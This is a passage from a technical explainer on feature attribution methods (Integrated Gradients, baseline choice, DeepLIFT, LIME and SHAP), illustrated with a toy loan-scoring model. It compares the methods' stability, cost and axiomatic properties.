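IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

With m = 10, six of the ten points lie on the sloping part of the lender's function (α = 0.1 to 0.6), so the attributions are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9 instead of 1. With m = 50, the average slope is 33/50 and the attributions add up to 0.99. With m = 1, the only point is the input itself, and with a baseline of zeros the method reduces to gradient × input.

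Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%. A translation network whose output varied more abruptly needed 100 to 1,000 steps. They advise users to add up the attributions, compare the total with the difference between the predictions for the input and the baseline, and use more steps if they don't match. This check takes little computation and catches most numerical errors, but it can't detect a bad baseline, because the attributions add up to that difference whichever baseline is used.

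Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so Integrated Gradients requires tens or hundreds of times as much computation as saliency. The steps are independent, so a graphics processor can run many at once. The user chooses the number of steps, the output and the baseline. The main practical advantage of Integrated Gradients over DeepLIFT is that it requires no changes to the network and no special rules for its layers.

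Sundararajan and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients on five networks and found faults in two of them. One network sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for. Attributions showed that it had learned sensible cues, such as "how many" for a number, but also treated the name "Charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. The other network predicted whether a molecule would act on a given target, such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. The cause was the network's design, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. A developer could have found either fault with an imperfect attribution method, as long as it pointed to the right part of the input.

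### What makes a good baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues set two conditions for a baseline. The network's score for the class should be close to zero at the baseline, so that the attributions add up to approximately the score for the input. The baseline should also contain no signal. A near-zero score does not ensure this, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero. If that photograph were the baseline for a picture of an elephant, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

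A black image or random noise meets both conditions for many image networks. For text, they set each word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it in the network, to zero. No real word has this embedding, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers, so zero represents an unimportant word. For the translation network, they kept the sentence's start and end markers and set everything else to zero.

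For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues encoded each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for the other three. In the simulation, they used the background frequencies of the letters as the baseline: 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Since none of these is 0 or 1, every entry of a real sequence differs from the baseline and can receive credit. In an image, some pixels may equal the baseline, and those pixels receive no credit.

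### Why black pixels get no credit

Both methods end by multiplying by the feature's difference from the baseline. If a pixel is black and the baseline is black, the difference is zero, and so is the attribution, however strongly the network relies on that pixel. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, gives the example of a black camera. The black pixels of its body almost certainly help the network recognise a camera, but they cannot appear in the heatmap. Pixels that are dark but not black appear only faintly.

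A black baseline is common for photographs of the retina, but *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects it for skin cancer because melanomas are often dark. With a black baseline, a heatmap could show almost nothing on the lesion that led to the diagnosis. The paper tries random noise instead, including a baseline made by adding noise to the original image. The difference between the image and that baseline is pure noise, so in a single run the sign of each pixel's difference, and therefore of its attribution, is random.

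The same thing happens in tables. If a bank's baseline is an applicant with no debts, another applicant with no debts gets no credit for that, even if it was the main reason for her approval. The lender's function shows how much the choice can matter. The application is (1, 0.5) in every row, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives the same results as Integrated Gradients:

| Baseline | Its score | Credit for income | Credit for savings |
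|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, savings equal their baseline value and receive no attribution. The last three baselines have the same score, so the increase to explain is 0.5 each time, but the share attributed to income ranges from half to all of it.

These rows are all valid answers to different questions, such as why this applicant did better than one with the same savings and no income. A bank can choose the comparison its customer cares about, but the right comparison for a photograph is much less clear. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, cite an argument by Ancona and others that this ambiguity is unavoidable. Any baseline has to be an input the network can accept, so a black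 pixel can always mean either "nothing here" or "something black here".

### Other baselines

The obvious remedy is another fixed image. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists white images, noise, and the average or median of the training images. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds blurred copies of the input and a "maximum distance" image, in which every pixel takes the value farthest from its own. Each of them solves the problem of black pixels at some cost:

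| Baseline | Pixels that get little or no credit | Other drawback |
|---|---|---|
| White | white ones | unlike ordinary photographs |
| Average of the training images | those close to the average | a nearly uniform grey for varied photographs |
| Random noise | a random selection | changes with each draw; unlike ordinary photographs |
| Blurred copy | those in smooth areas, which blurring barely changes | large shapes remain visible |
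| Maximum distance | none | amounts to a crude negative, so outlines remain |

A baseline unlike ordinary photographs is a problem because the network has never learned how to handle such images. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises this objection to both black images and noise. Part of the path from such a baseline to the input also passes through unfamiliar images, and the gradients there count as much as any others in the average.

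Studies of brain scans, climate data, credit cards and ordinary photographs all found that different baselines led to different attributions, according to the review by Morasso and colleagues. Sturmfels and others compared black, noisy, blurred and maximum-distance images as baselines and concluded that none was best. Arras and others got better results from average images and average colours than from zeros. These findings don't establish a general rule, but they count against using zeros by default, as much software does.

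*Expected Gradients* uses many baselines instead of one. It draws a random training image x′ and a random point α on the line from x′ to the input, computes the slopes there, and repeats:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Each draw needs only one point, so 200 draws take about as much computation as Integrated Gradients with 200 steps. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) compares the two on a photograph classifier with that amount of computation. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline fails to highlight black pixels, while Expected Gradients doesn't have to ignore any single colour. Expected Gradients attributions explain the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, which is often a natural comparison for tabular data. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*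 (2023) notes that Deep SHAP extends DeepLIFT in the same way.

Averaging over baselines reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. If the model is a weighted sum, the slope for feature i is always its weight wᵢ, and the formula reduces to wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ′). A pixel whose brightness equals its average across the baselines then gets no credit, just as a black pixel gets none from a black baseline. This is reasonable for explaining what makes the image unusual, but less so for explaining what the network used.

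Other researchers choose a baseline by how the network responds to it instead of how it looks. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that the idea of a "missing" feature is vague because nobody has a measure of it. It proposes using *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the network gives every class the same probability. One version, which *Best of both worlds* also tests, looks for a high-entropy baseline that is still close to the input.

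A generative model can produce a realistic baseline. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes Latent Integrated Gradients, a method for medical scans in which an image generator edits the scan until the classifier's output is close to zero. For a scan of a diseased lung, the baseline might be the same lung without the disease. The path runs through the generator's internal representation, so every image along it should look plausible. However, the formula multiplies slopes from this curved path by the straight-line difference between the scan and the baseline. The attributions therefore need not add up to the change in the prediction, so their total can no longer be used as a simple check. They also depend on what the generator has learned to draw.

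Morasso and colleagues look for baselines on the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs where the model favours neither of two classes. A positive attribution then means that a feature moved the case from undecided towards the predicted class. They want signs that can be read this way in medicine, for instance to tell whether a larger hippocampus, a brain region, counts towards "healthy" or "Alzheimer's disease". Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and selects the best one for each input.

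The choice of a point on the boundary matters as much as the boundary itself. If the lender approves every application that scores 0.5 or more, the last three baselines in the earlier table all lie exactly on the boundary, but each results in a different division of credit. The algorithm needs a further criterion to choose among such points, and a different criterion could lead to a different explanation. Morasso and colleagues have tested theirs only on synthetic data. Until there is better evidence, a user can follow the advice of Shrikumar and colleagues to try several baselines, and trust a ranking of features more if it stays the same.

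## How LIME and SHAP work

LIME and the general version of SHAP use only a model's outputs. They score copies of the input with some features missing and work out each feature's credit from those scores. The lender's application (1, 0.5) has two features, income and savings, so there are only four copies to score. Here a missing feature takes the value 0:

| Income | Savings | Copy | Score | Weight in LIME |
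|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| present | missing | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| missing | present | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| missing | missing | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |

From these scores LIME gets 0.667 for income and 0.167 for savings, while SHAP gets 0.75 and 0.25.

### LIME

LIME's features need not be the model's own inputs. A text classifier may represent a word by hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so Ribeiro and colleagues use features that a person can recognise. LIME explains a prediction in five steps:

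1. Choose the features. In a text these are the words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as *superpixels*.
2. Make altered copies of the input by removing features at random, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted scores, using only a few features. Its slopes are the attributions.

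The fitted model is the *surrogate*. If f is the model and x the input, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for each feature that is present. L adds up the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by the weight of the copy:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

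D is the distance between the copy and the original. The *kernel width* σ sets how fast the weight falls as D grows. Ω penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to limit the surrogate to K features, by setting it to zero for surrogates within that limit and to infinity for all others. Finding the best K features would take too long, so LIME picks them with the *Lasso*, a regression that penalises large slopes and sets many of them to zero. LIME then refits the slopes of the chosen features without that penalty.

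The lender's weights in the table follow from this formula if D² is the number of missing features and σ is about 1.2. The surrogate has the form g = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, and LIME chooses b, w₁ and w₂ to minimise

(1 − b − w₁ − w₂)² + 0.5(1 − b − w₁)² + 0.5(0.5 − b − w₂)² + 0.25(0 − b)²

The solution is w₁ = 2/3 for income, w₂ = 1/6 for savings and an intercept b of 2/9, or about 0.222. For the full application the surrogate predicts 0.222 + 0.667 + 0.167 = 1.056, although the lender's scores never exceed 1. A straight-line surrogate can't reproduce a score that levels off, so the fit leaves errors spread over the four copies, and LIME therefore lacks completeness.

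LIME has revealed faults in real models that were not apparent from their test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the words with the largest slopes included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

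The running time depends mostly on step 3. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

The choice of features limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro", which a list of patches can't explain because the tone covers the whole image. They also suggest showing users how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, because the slopes may mean little if the fit is poor.

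### Columns in a table

Words and patches can be present or absent, but a column such as income always has some value. The standard software therefore divides each column into four bins with equal numbers of training cases, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. It then makes 5,000 artificial rows by picking a bin at random for every column and drawing a value within that bin. A feature counts as present when its value falls in the same bin as the applicant's.

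Because the software draws each column separately, it can generate a 19-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job. It also returns the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, for any two applicants who share all their bins, even if the model scores them differently. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of a bin boundary can get quite different explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) describes explanations that fluctuate between neighbouring inputs as having low *regularity*.

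Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the number of bins can make a feature disappear. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 (thousand euros), the model adds 0.005 to the score for each thousand, and the applicant earns 52. For a model that is a weighted sum, LIME's slope is the weight times the gap between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means:

- With four bins, she is in the bin from 50 to 75, whose mean is 62.5. The other means average 45.8, so income gets 0.005 × 16.7, or about 0.083.
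- With five bins, she is in the bin from 40 to 60, whose mean is 50. The other means also average 50, so income gets 0.

Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a defect. The problem is that a setting most users never look at determines whether income appears in the explanation. The zero itself is defensible, because her income is close to the average and SHAP would give it only 0.005 × (52 − 50) = 0.01.

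### How close is close enough?

Widening the kernel changes the lender's explanation even though LIME scores the same four copies:

| Weight with one feature missing | Kernel width σ | Income | Savings | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.545 | 0.045 | 1.004 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.056 |
| 1 | unlimited | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.125 |

With the narrow kernel income gets twelve times as much credit as savings, and with the widest one only three times as much. The narrow kernel also fits the original application best. (The last row matches SHAP's values only because there are just two features.)

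On larger models, the width can reverse an attribution's sign. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with a model trained on wine data, where one feature counts for the prediction at some widths and against it at others. In their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), they proved for a simplified version of LIME that changing a parameter can remove important features from the explanation.

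With its default width for tables, LIME describes the model's behaviour over most of the data more than its behaviour near one applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg give that width as √(0.75d) for d columns. Under their weighting formula, a row that falls in a different bin from the applicant's in every column still has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for a row that matches in every column. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives the default as 0.75√d instead, which would lower the 0.51 only to 0.41.

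Garreau and von Luxburg nevertheless recommend wide kernels, because all the slopes shrink towards zero when the kernel is very narrow. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) ran LIME repeatedly on a curve with a single feature. As they widened the kernel, the slopes varied less between runs, but the straight line followed the curve less closely.

The right width depends on how sharply the model's output curves near the input. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that choosing a reasonable width is difficult or impossible when the model's shape is unknown. LIME users usually don't know the shape, because if they did, they would have little need for a surrogate.

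### Why two runs can disagree

With two features, LIME can score every possible copy, so its result doesn't depend on chance. An image with 20 patches has 2²⁰ possible copies, over a million, and LIME scores only a random sample of them. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to the resulting noise, but in later experiments it was not.

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction from a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 artificial cases and picked the five most important features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. A doctor who ran LIME twice on the same patient and model could see two different lists of features.

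LIME can be less stable on images. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one image, with a different random seed and 16,384 altered copies each time. The Jaccard index of the two explanations was below 0.4. This index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both, so two lists of equal length with that score would share fewer than six items in ten.

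They trace the problem to the default kernel width for images, 0.25. A copy with one patch missing gets a weight of e⁻¹⁶, about one ten-millionth. If half of the 20 patches are missing, the weight is about 10⁻⁷⁰. The software keeps each patch with probability one half, so only about 2 copies in 100,000 have at most one patch missing, and even a sample of 16,384 copies will usually contain none. The software also applies a *ridge* penalty, which pulls every slope towards zero. When nearly all the weights are negligible, this penalty outweighs the data.

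The 2016 paper describes a different sampling method, which first picks at random how many features to keep. With 20 patches, about one copy in ten would then be missing at most one patch. Some of the instability that Tan and colleagues found therefore seems to come from the software's sampling rather than from the idea of a local surrogate.

### Variants that try to fix LIME

By my count, the survey by Knab lists 48 variants of LIME, and 20 of them address stability. They differ in which part of LIME's procedure they change.

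*S-LIME* increases the number of samples until the choice of features is stable. Whenever the Lasso is about to add a feature, Zhou and colleagues test whether that feature's lead over the runner-up would probably hold in a fresh sample. If the lead is only half as large as the test requires, they draw four times as many samples and start again. When two features matter equally, no number of samples will separate them, so the algorithm needs a limit on how many it draws.

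*GLIME* changes how LIME samples copies. One version draws each copy with a probability proportional to its weight, whereas LIME draws copies evenly and gives most of them almost no weight. This version converges to the same answer as LIME with far fewer samples. It still doesn't make a width of 0.25 usable, because by the same formula only about one in 440,000 copies of an image with 20 patches would lose a patch. Another version adds small random changes to the original input, which keeps the samples close to it. LIME's copies of photographs lie far from the original, at a distance of about 0.7 times the size of the image measured as a list of numbers.

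*DLIME* uses real training cases near the input instead of random samples, so repeated runs give the same explanation. Visani and colleagues warn, however, that the surrogate may fit badly where there are few training cases. *ABLE* (2025) names CALIME and USLIME as other variants that improve the sampling.

*OptiLIME* chooses the kernel width automatically. The user sets how closely the surrogate must fit, and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that achieves it, since wider kernels are more stable. Visani and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts risk of death, trained on the health records of 14,407 people, with a required fit (R²) of 0.9. An extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old but only 0.79 points for a 49-year-old, a difference that a single global slope would hide. They also argue for dropping the ridge penalty, because the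 model's outputs contain no noise for it to suppress. The search needs many LIME runs, and in their one-feature example it tried 60 widths.

*BayLIME* (2020), a Bayesian variant, can combine the samples with prior knowledge. This makes explanations from small samples more consistent, but they can be consistently wrong if the prior is wrong. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), also Bayesian, attaches a range of uncertainty to each attribution. The range shrinks toward zero with more samples, but the error from fitting a straight line to a curved model remains. The lender's 1.056 is an error of this kind, since no sampling was involved.

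Some variants therefore replace the straight line. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* fits a line that can bend and reports smaller errors than LIME's, while *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a kind of decision tree. Both are more accurate but less simple, because a feature may no longer have a single slope for a user to quote.

It is hard to tell which variant is best. Knab found code for only about half of them, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME. Until someone compares them systematically, a user can at least run LIME several times to check whether the explanations agree. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures of this agreement. One is based on whether the runs select the same features, and the other on whether each feature's slope is statistically equal across runs.

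### The Shapley value

SHAP divides the credit by adding the features one at a time. What a feature adds to the score depends on which features came before it, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The lender has two:

| Order | Credit for income | Credit for savings |
|---|---|---|
| income, then savings | 1 | 0 |
| savings, then income | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In each order, the first feature gets credit for the rise it causes on its own, and the second gets the rest. The credits in each order add up to 1, so the average credits do too.

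The general formula groups the orders by which features come before feature i. Let N be the set of all n features, S a subset without i, and v(S) the score when only the features in S are present. Then

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the lender it is 1/2 each time. Income therefore gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and savings get ½(0.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

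Integrated Gradients gave 2/3 and 1/3 because its path raises both features together. SHAP averages over paths that raise one feature fully before raising the next. Lundberg and Lee prefer the Shapley value because it is the only additive attribution that satisfies three conditions they set, including completeness.

### Why exact values are expensive

The Shapley value formula needs a score for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 20 have over a million and 30 have over a billion. If each score is an average over 100 rows of data, explaining one prediction with 20 features takes more than 100 million runs of the model.

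SHAP's main versions avoid this cost in different ways:

| Version | Models | Main assumption | What it approximates | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | any | features are independent | scores only a sample of the subsets | often thousands of model runs |
| TreeSHAP | decision trees and sums of trees | depends on how it removes features | nothing, once removal is defined | grows with trees × leaves × depth² |
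| DeepSHAP | neural networks | features are independent | combines the layers as if they were linear | one forward and one backward pass per reference input |

*KernelSHAP* fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but it drops the complexity penalty and uses different weights. A copy with k of the n features present gets the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are missing, so the surrogate must match the model exactly in those two cases. For the lender this fixes the intercept at 0 and forces the two slopes to add up to 1. The copies with one feature have equal weights, and the best fit is 0.75 and 0.25.

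These weights differ sharply from LIME's. With 15 features, a copy that keeps only one feature and a copy that lacks only one both get a weight of 0.067, while copies with seven or eight features each get 0.00004. LIME gives little weight to a copy with only one feature left because it is far from the original.

Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of 100, making 200 estimates at each sample size. KernelSHAP's estimates settled with fewer model runs than those of an older method that samples each feature's Shapley value separately. LIME's estimates could differ markedly from the Shapley values. Because KernelSHAP usually samples the subsets of features, its results vary from one run to the next. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* presents a version that reports this uncertainty.

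*TreeSHAP* uses the fact that each leaf of a tree depends only on the features tested on the path to it. The Shapley values of a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values, so the algorithm can handle the trees separately. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, the product in the table is 400,000, so the computation is fast.

The original TreeSHAP handles a missing feature by following both branches wherever the tree tests that feature, weighting each branch by the number of training cases that took it. For the single tree that refuses anyone who owes more than 20,000 euros, suppose 30% of the training applicants owe more. If refusal scores 0 and approval scores 1, the score without the debt feature is 0.7. An applicant who owes 25,000 euros scores 0, so TreeSHAP gives her debt −0.7, whereas saliency gave it zero.

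*DeepSHAP* computes Shapley values for the small components of a network and combines them with DeepLIFT's chain rule. Lundberg and Lee can compute these values exactly for weighted sums, units with a single input such as the ReLU, and units that take a maximum. For example, if a unit outputs the larger of 0.9 and 0.6 and the baseline is zero, the first input has a Shapley value of 0.6 and the second 0.3.

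Even when DeepSHAP's values are exact for each component of a network, they may not be exact for the whole network. The lender's network contains only a weighted sum, a ReLU and a final subtraction. With the baseline (0, 0), DeepSHAP returns 2/3 and 1/3, as DeepLIFT does, but the Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.25. Readers of a study that reports "SHAP values" for a neural network therefore need to know which version of SHAP it used.

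### What it means to remove a feature

So far a missing feature has simply taken the value 0, but other substitutes are possible. Sarpong and Commey regard the choice between them as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution, and distinguish three options:

- *A baseline:* replace the missing features with fixed reference values, and score the result once.
- *Draws from the data:* replace them with the values of a random past applicant, and average the scores over many such applicants.
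- *Conditional draws:* do the same, but use only past applicants who share the values of the features that are present.

The options can disagree when features are correlated. Suppose a lender's model scores an applicant 1 if her income is high and 0 if it is low, and ignores her savings. Among 100 past applicants, 40 had high income and high savings, 40 had low income and low savings, 10 had high income but low savings, and 10 had low income but high savings. The applicant has high income and high savings, and scores 1.

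| Removal by | Score with neither | With income only | With savings only | With both | Credit for income | Credit for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline, both low | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| draws from the data | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| conditional draws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The last row differs because knowing only that her savings are high raises the expected score from 0.5 to 0.8, since 40 of the 50 past applicants with high savings also had high income. Savings therefore receive credit even though the model never uses them.

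### The case for each choice

A baseline suits a user who has a particular comparison in mind. It also requires the least computation of the options, with one model run per subset. Its weakness, shared with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, is that a feature that equals its baseline value gets no credit.

Independent draws from the data suit someone who wants to know which features the model uses, because a feature that the model ignores always gets zero credit. An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses an applicant's age would be misled if age received credit only because it correlates with income.

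Such draws can create applicants who could not exist, like the 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model never learned to score such people, so its scores for them may be arbitrary, but they still count in the average. A dishonest lender can exploit this with a model that behaves differently on artificial cases. Slack and others used this method to manipulate the explanations of LIME and SHAP.

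Conditional draws avoid impossible applicants. They suit someone who wants to know how much each feature helps predict the model's score, including through its relationship with other features. For example, a regulator worried about indirect discrimination may want a trait that predicts refusals to receive attribution even if the model never uses it. But this makes the attributions unsuitable for finding out which features the model uses.

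The two approaches disagree most clearly when the features are perfectly correlated. Suppose half of all applicants are high on both income and savings, and the other half are low on both. One model uses only income and another uses only savings, each scoring high as 1 and low as 0, so they give every real applicant the same score. For an applicant who is high on both, draws from the data give (income, savings) attributions of (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second, while conditional draws give (0.25, 0.25) for both models. Someone about to change a model's code needs the attributions from the data draws, because they show which feature the model uses. But a researcher studying only how real applicants fare may reasonably object to two different explanations of identical decisions.

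Conditional draws are also much harder to compute. Ten features with four levels each give over a million combinations, so even a large dataset may contain nobody who matches the applicant on most features. The user must then estimate the missing values with another model, which can introduce further errors.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional draws but allow two simplifying assumptions in their practical estimators. If the features are independent, unconditional draws from the data give the same result as conditional draws. If the model is also linear, it can be run once with each missing feature set to its average value. For the new lender, savings has a SHAP value of 0.15 under their definition but 0 under KernelSHAP with the independence assumption.

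The linearity assumption can cause a separate error. Suppose half of the original lender's past applicants were (0, 0), who score 0, and half were (1, 1), who score 1. Their average score is 0.5, but the average applicant, (0.5, 0.5), scores 1. If an explanation starts from the average applicant, there is no increase to divide between the features for someone who scores 1.

TreeSHAP's branch counts fall between the two kinds of draws. With the same 100 past applicants and a model that approves only people who are high on both features, a tree can test income or savings first and make identical decisions. If it tests income first, the original TreeSHAP gives the applicant 0.45 for income and 0.15 for savings. If it tests savings first, the two numbers swap. The training cases that reach the second test have already passed the first, so the branch counts include the correlation in one direction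 only. A later version of TreeSHAP uses draws from the data instead and gives both features the same credit whichever test comes first.

A user who doesn't need separate numbers for correlated features can sometimes avoid the dispute by treating them as one feature. If the user adds and removes income and savings together, the new lender's applicant gets 0.5 for her "finances" with either kind of draw from the data.

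## What has been proved about the six methods

For the application (1, 0.5), the lender's score is 1, compared with 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The six methods divide this rise between income and savings as follows:

| Method | Income | Savings | Total | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| LIME | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 | no |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | yes, unless the network multiplies signals |
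| Integrated Gradients | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 | yes |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | yes |

LIME's numbers are for a kernel width of about 1.2, and SHAP's assume that a missing feature takes its baseline value.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows the exception for DeepLIFT with a network that computes max(0, x₁ − 1) × max(0, x₂). The output is 2 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). If the software uses ordinary slopes for the multiplication, DeepLIFT gives each input a credit of 2, so the credits add up to 4 instead of 2. Many recurrent networks and all transformers multiply signals in this way.

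Completeness doesn't determine whether savings should get a third of the credit or a quarter, so researchers have added axioms until only one method satisfies them all. Such a uniqueness proof supports the method only as far as the axioms are justified, and users may have good reasons to reject some of them.

### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues built Integrated Gradients around two axioms:

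- *Sensitivity:* if the input x and the baseline x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then the attribution aᵢ is not zero.
- *Implementation invariance:* if two networks F and G give the same output for every input, they get the same attributions, however each network arranges its calculation.

An applicant with an income of 2 and no savings differs from the baseline only in income, and she scores 1 instead of 0. Sensitivity therefore requires a method to give income some credit. Saliency and guided backpropagation give it none, because the score is flat at that point. Sundararajan and colleagues say LIME may also fail, because all the altered copies it scores could lie in the flat region. Completeness guarantees sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, that feature must receive the whole difference in score.

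The argument for implementation invariance is that something as arbitrary as the random starting weights can determine which of two equivalent networks training produces. Saliency and Integrated Gradients satisfy this axiom because they rely on the slope of the function, which doesn't depend on how a network computes it. LIME and the model-agnostic versions of SHAP satisfy it because they use only the network's outputs.

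Guided backpropagation violates it even for the lender. The same scores come from a second network:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Here income and savings also have a direct route to the output without a ReLU. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal at the ReLU but keeps the direct route, so it returns (1, 1) at the application (1, 0.5), compared with (0, 0) for the original network. The zeros in the opening table therefore reflect how the lender's model was built rather than what it decides.

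DeepLIFT gives (2/3, 1/3) for both of these networks, but Sundararajan and colleagues found another pair for which its answers differ:

- Network A: max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- Network B: max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

The two can differ internally only when x₁ is below 1, and then both output 0. At (3, 1) both output 1. With the baseline (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Method | Network A | Network B |
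|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The attributions differ because the two networks subtract 1 in different places. Network A subtracts it in the final unit, which receives both x₁ and x₂. That unit's total input rises by 2 while its output rises by 1, so Rescale halves the credit of both variables. Network B subtracts 1 in a unit that receives only x₁, so only x₁ loses credit.

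Someone who studies how a network computes its answer might accept this, but a refused applicant has less reason to, because the bank could replace network A with network B without changing any decision.

DeepSHAP has the same weakness, because it applies Shapley values to one component at a time. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) uses the example of the product x₁x₂x₃, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros. DeepSHAP gives the inputs 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first. The Shapley values of the whole function are 1/3 each.

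### The three axioms behind SHAP

Lundberg and Lee base SHAP on a different set of axioms. Let v(S) again be the score when only the features in S are present, and φᵢ the attribution of feature i:

- *Local accuracy* is completeness under another name: the attributions φᵢ add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features.
- *Missingness:* a feature that is absent from the input being explained gets φᵢ = 0.
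- *Consistency:* take two models with scores v and v′. If v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every set S without i, then φᵢ′ ≥ φᵢ.

Consistency means that if a bank revises its model so that savings add at least as much to its output as before in every combination of features, the attribution to savings must not fall.

If savings add exactly the same amount in both models, consistency applies in both directions, so savings must get the same credit in both. The attributions can therefore depend only on the scores with features switched fully on or off. A second lender might score applications as x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so that savings count for less when income is high. For the application (1, 0.5), the four copies with features present or missing score 0, 1, 0.5 and 1, just as they do for the first lender. SHAP gives both lenders (0.75, 0.25). Integrated Gradients gives the second lender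 (0.75, 0.25) but the first (0.667, 0.333). It violates consistency because it also uses the scores in between, which SHAP does not use.

Lundberg and Lee state that the Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy all three axioms. They adapt a 1985 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young, which also requires *symmetry*, meaning that two features that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit. They leave symmetry out because they claim it follows from consistency.

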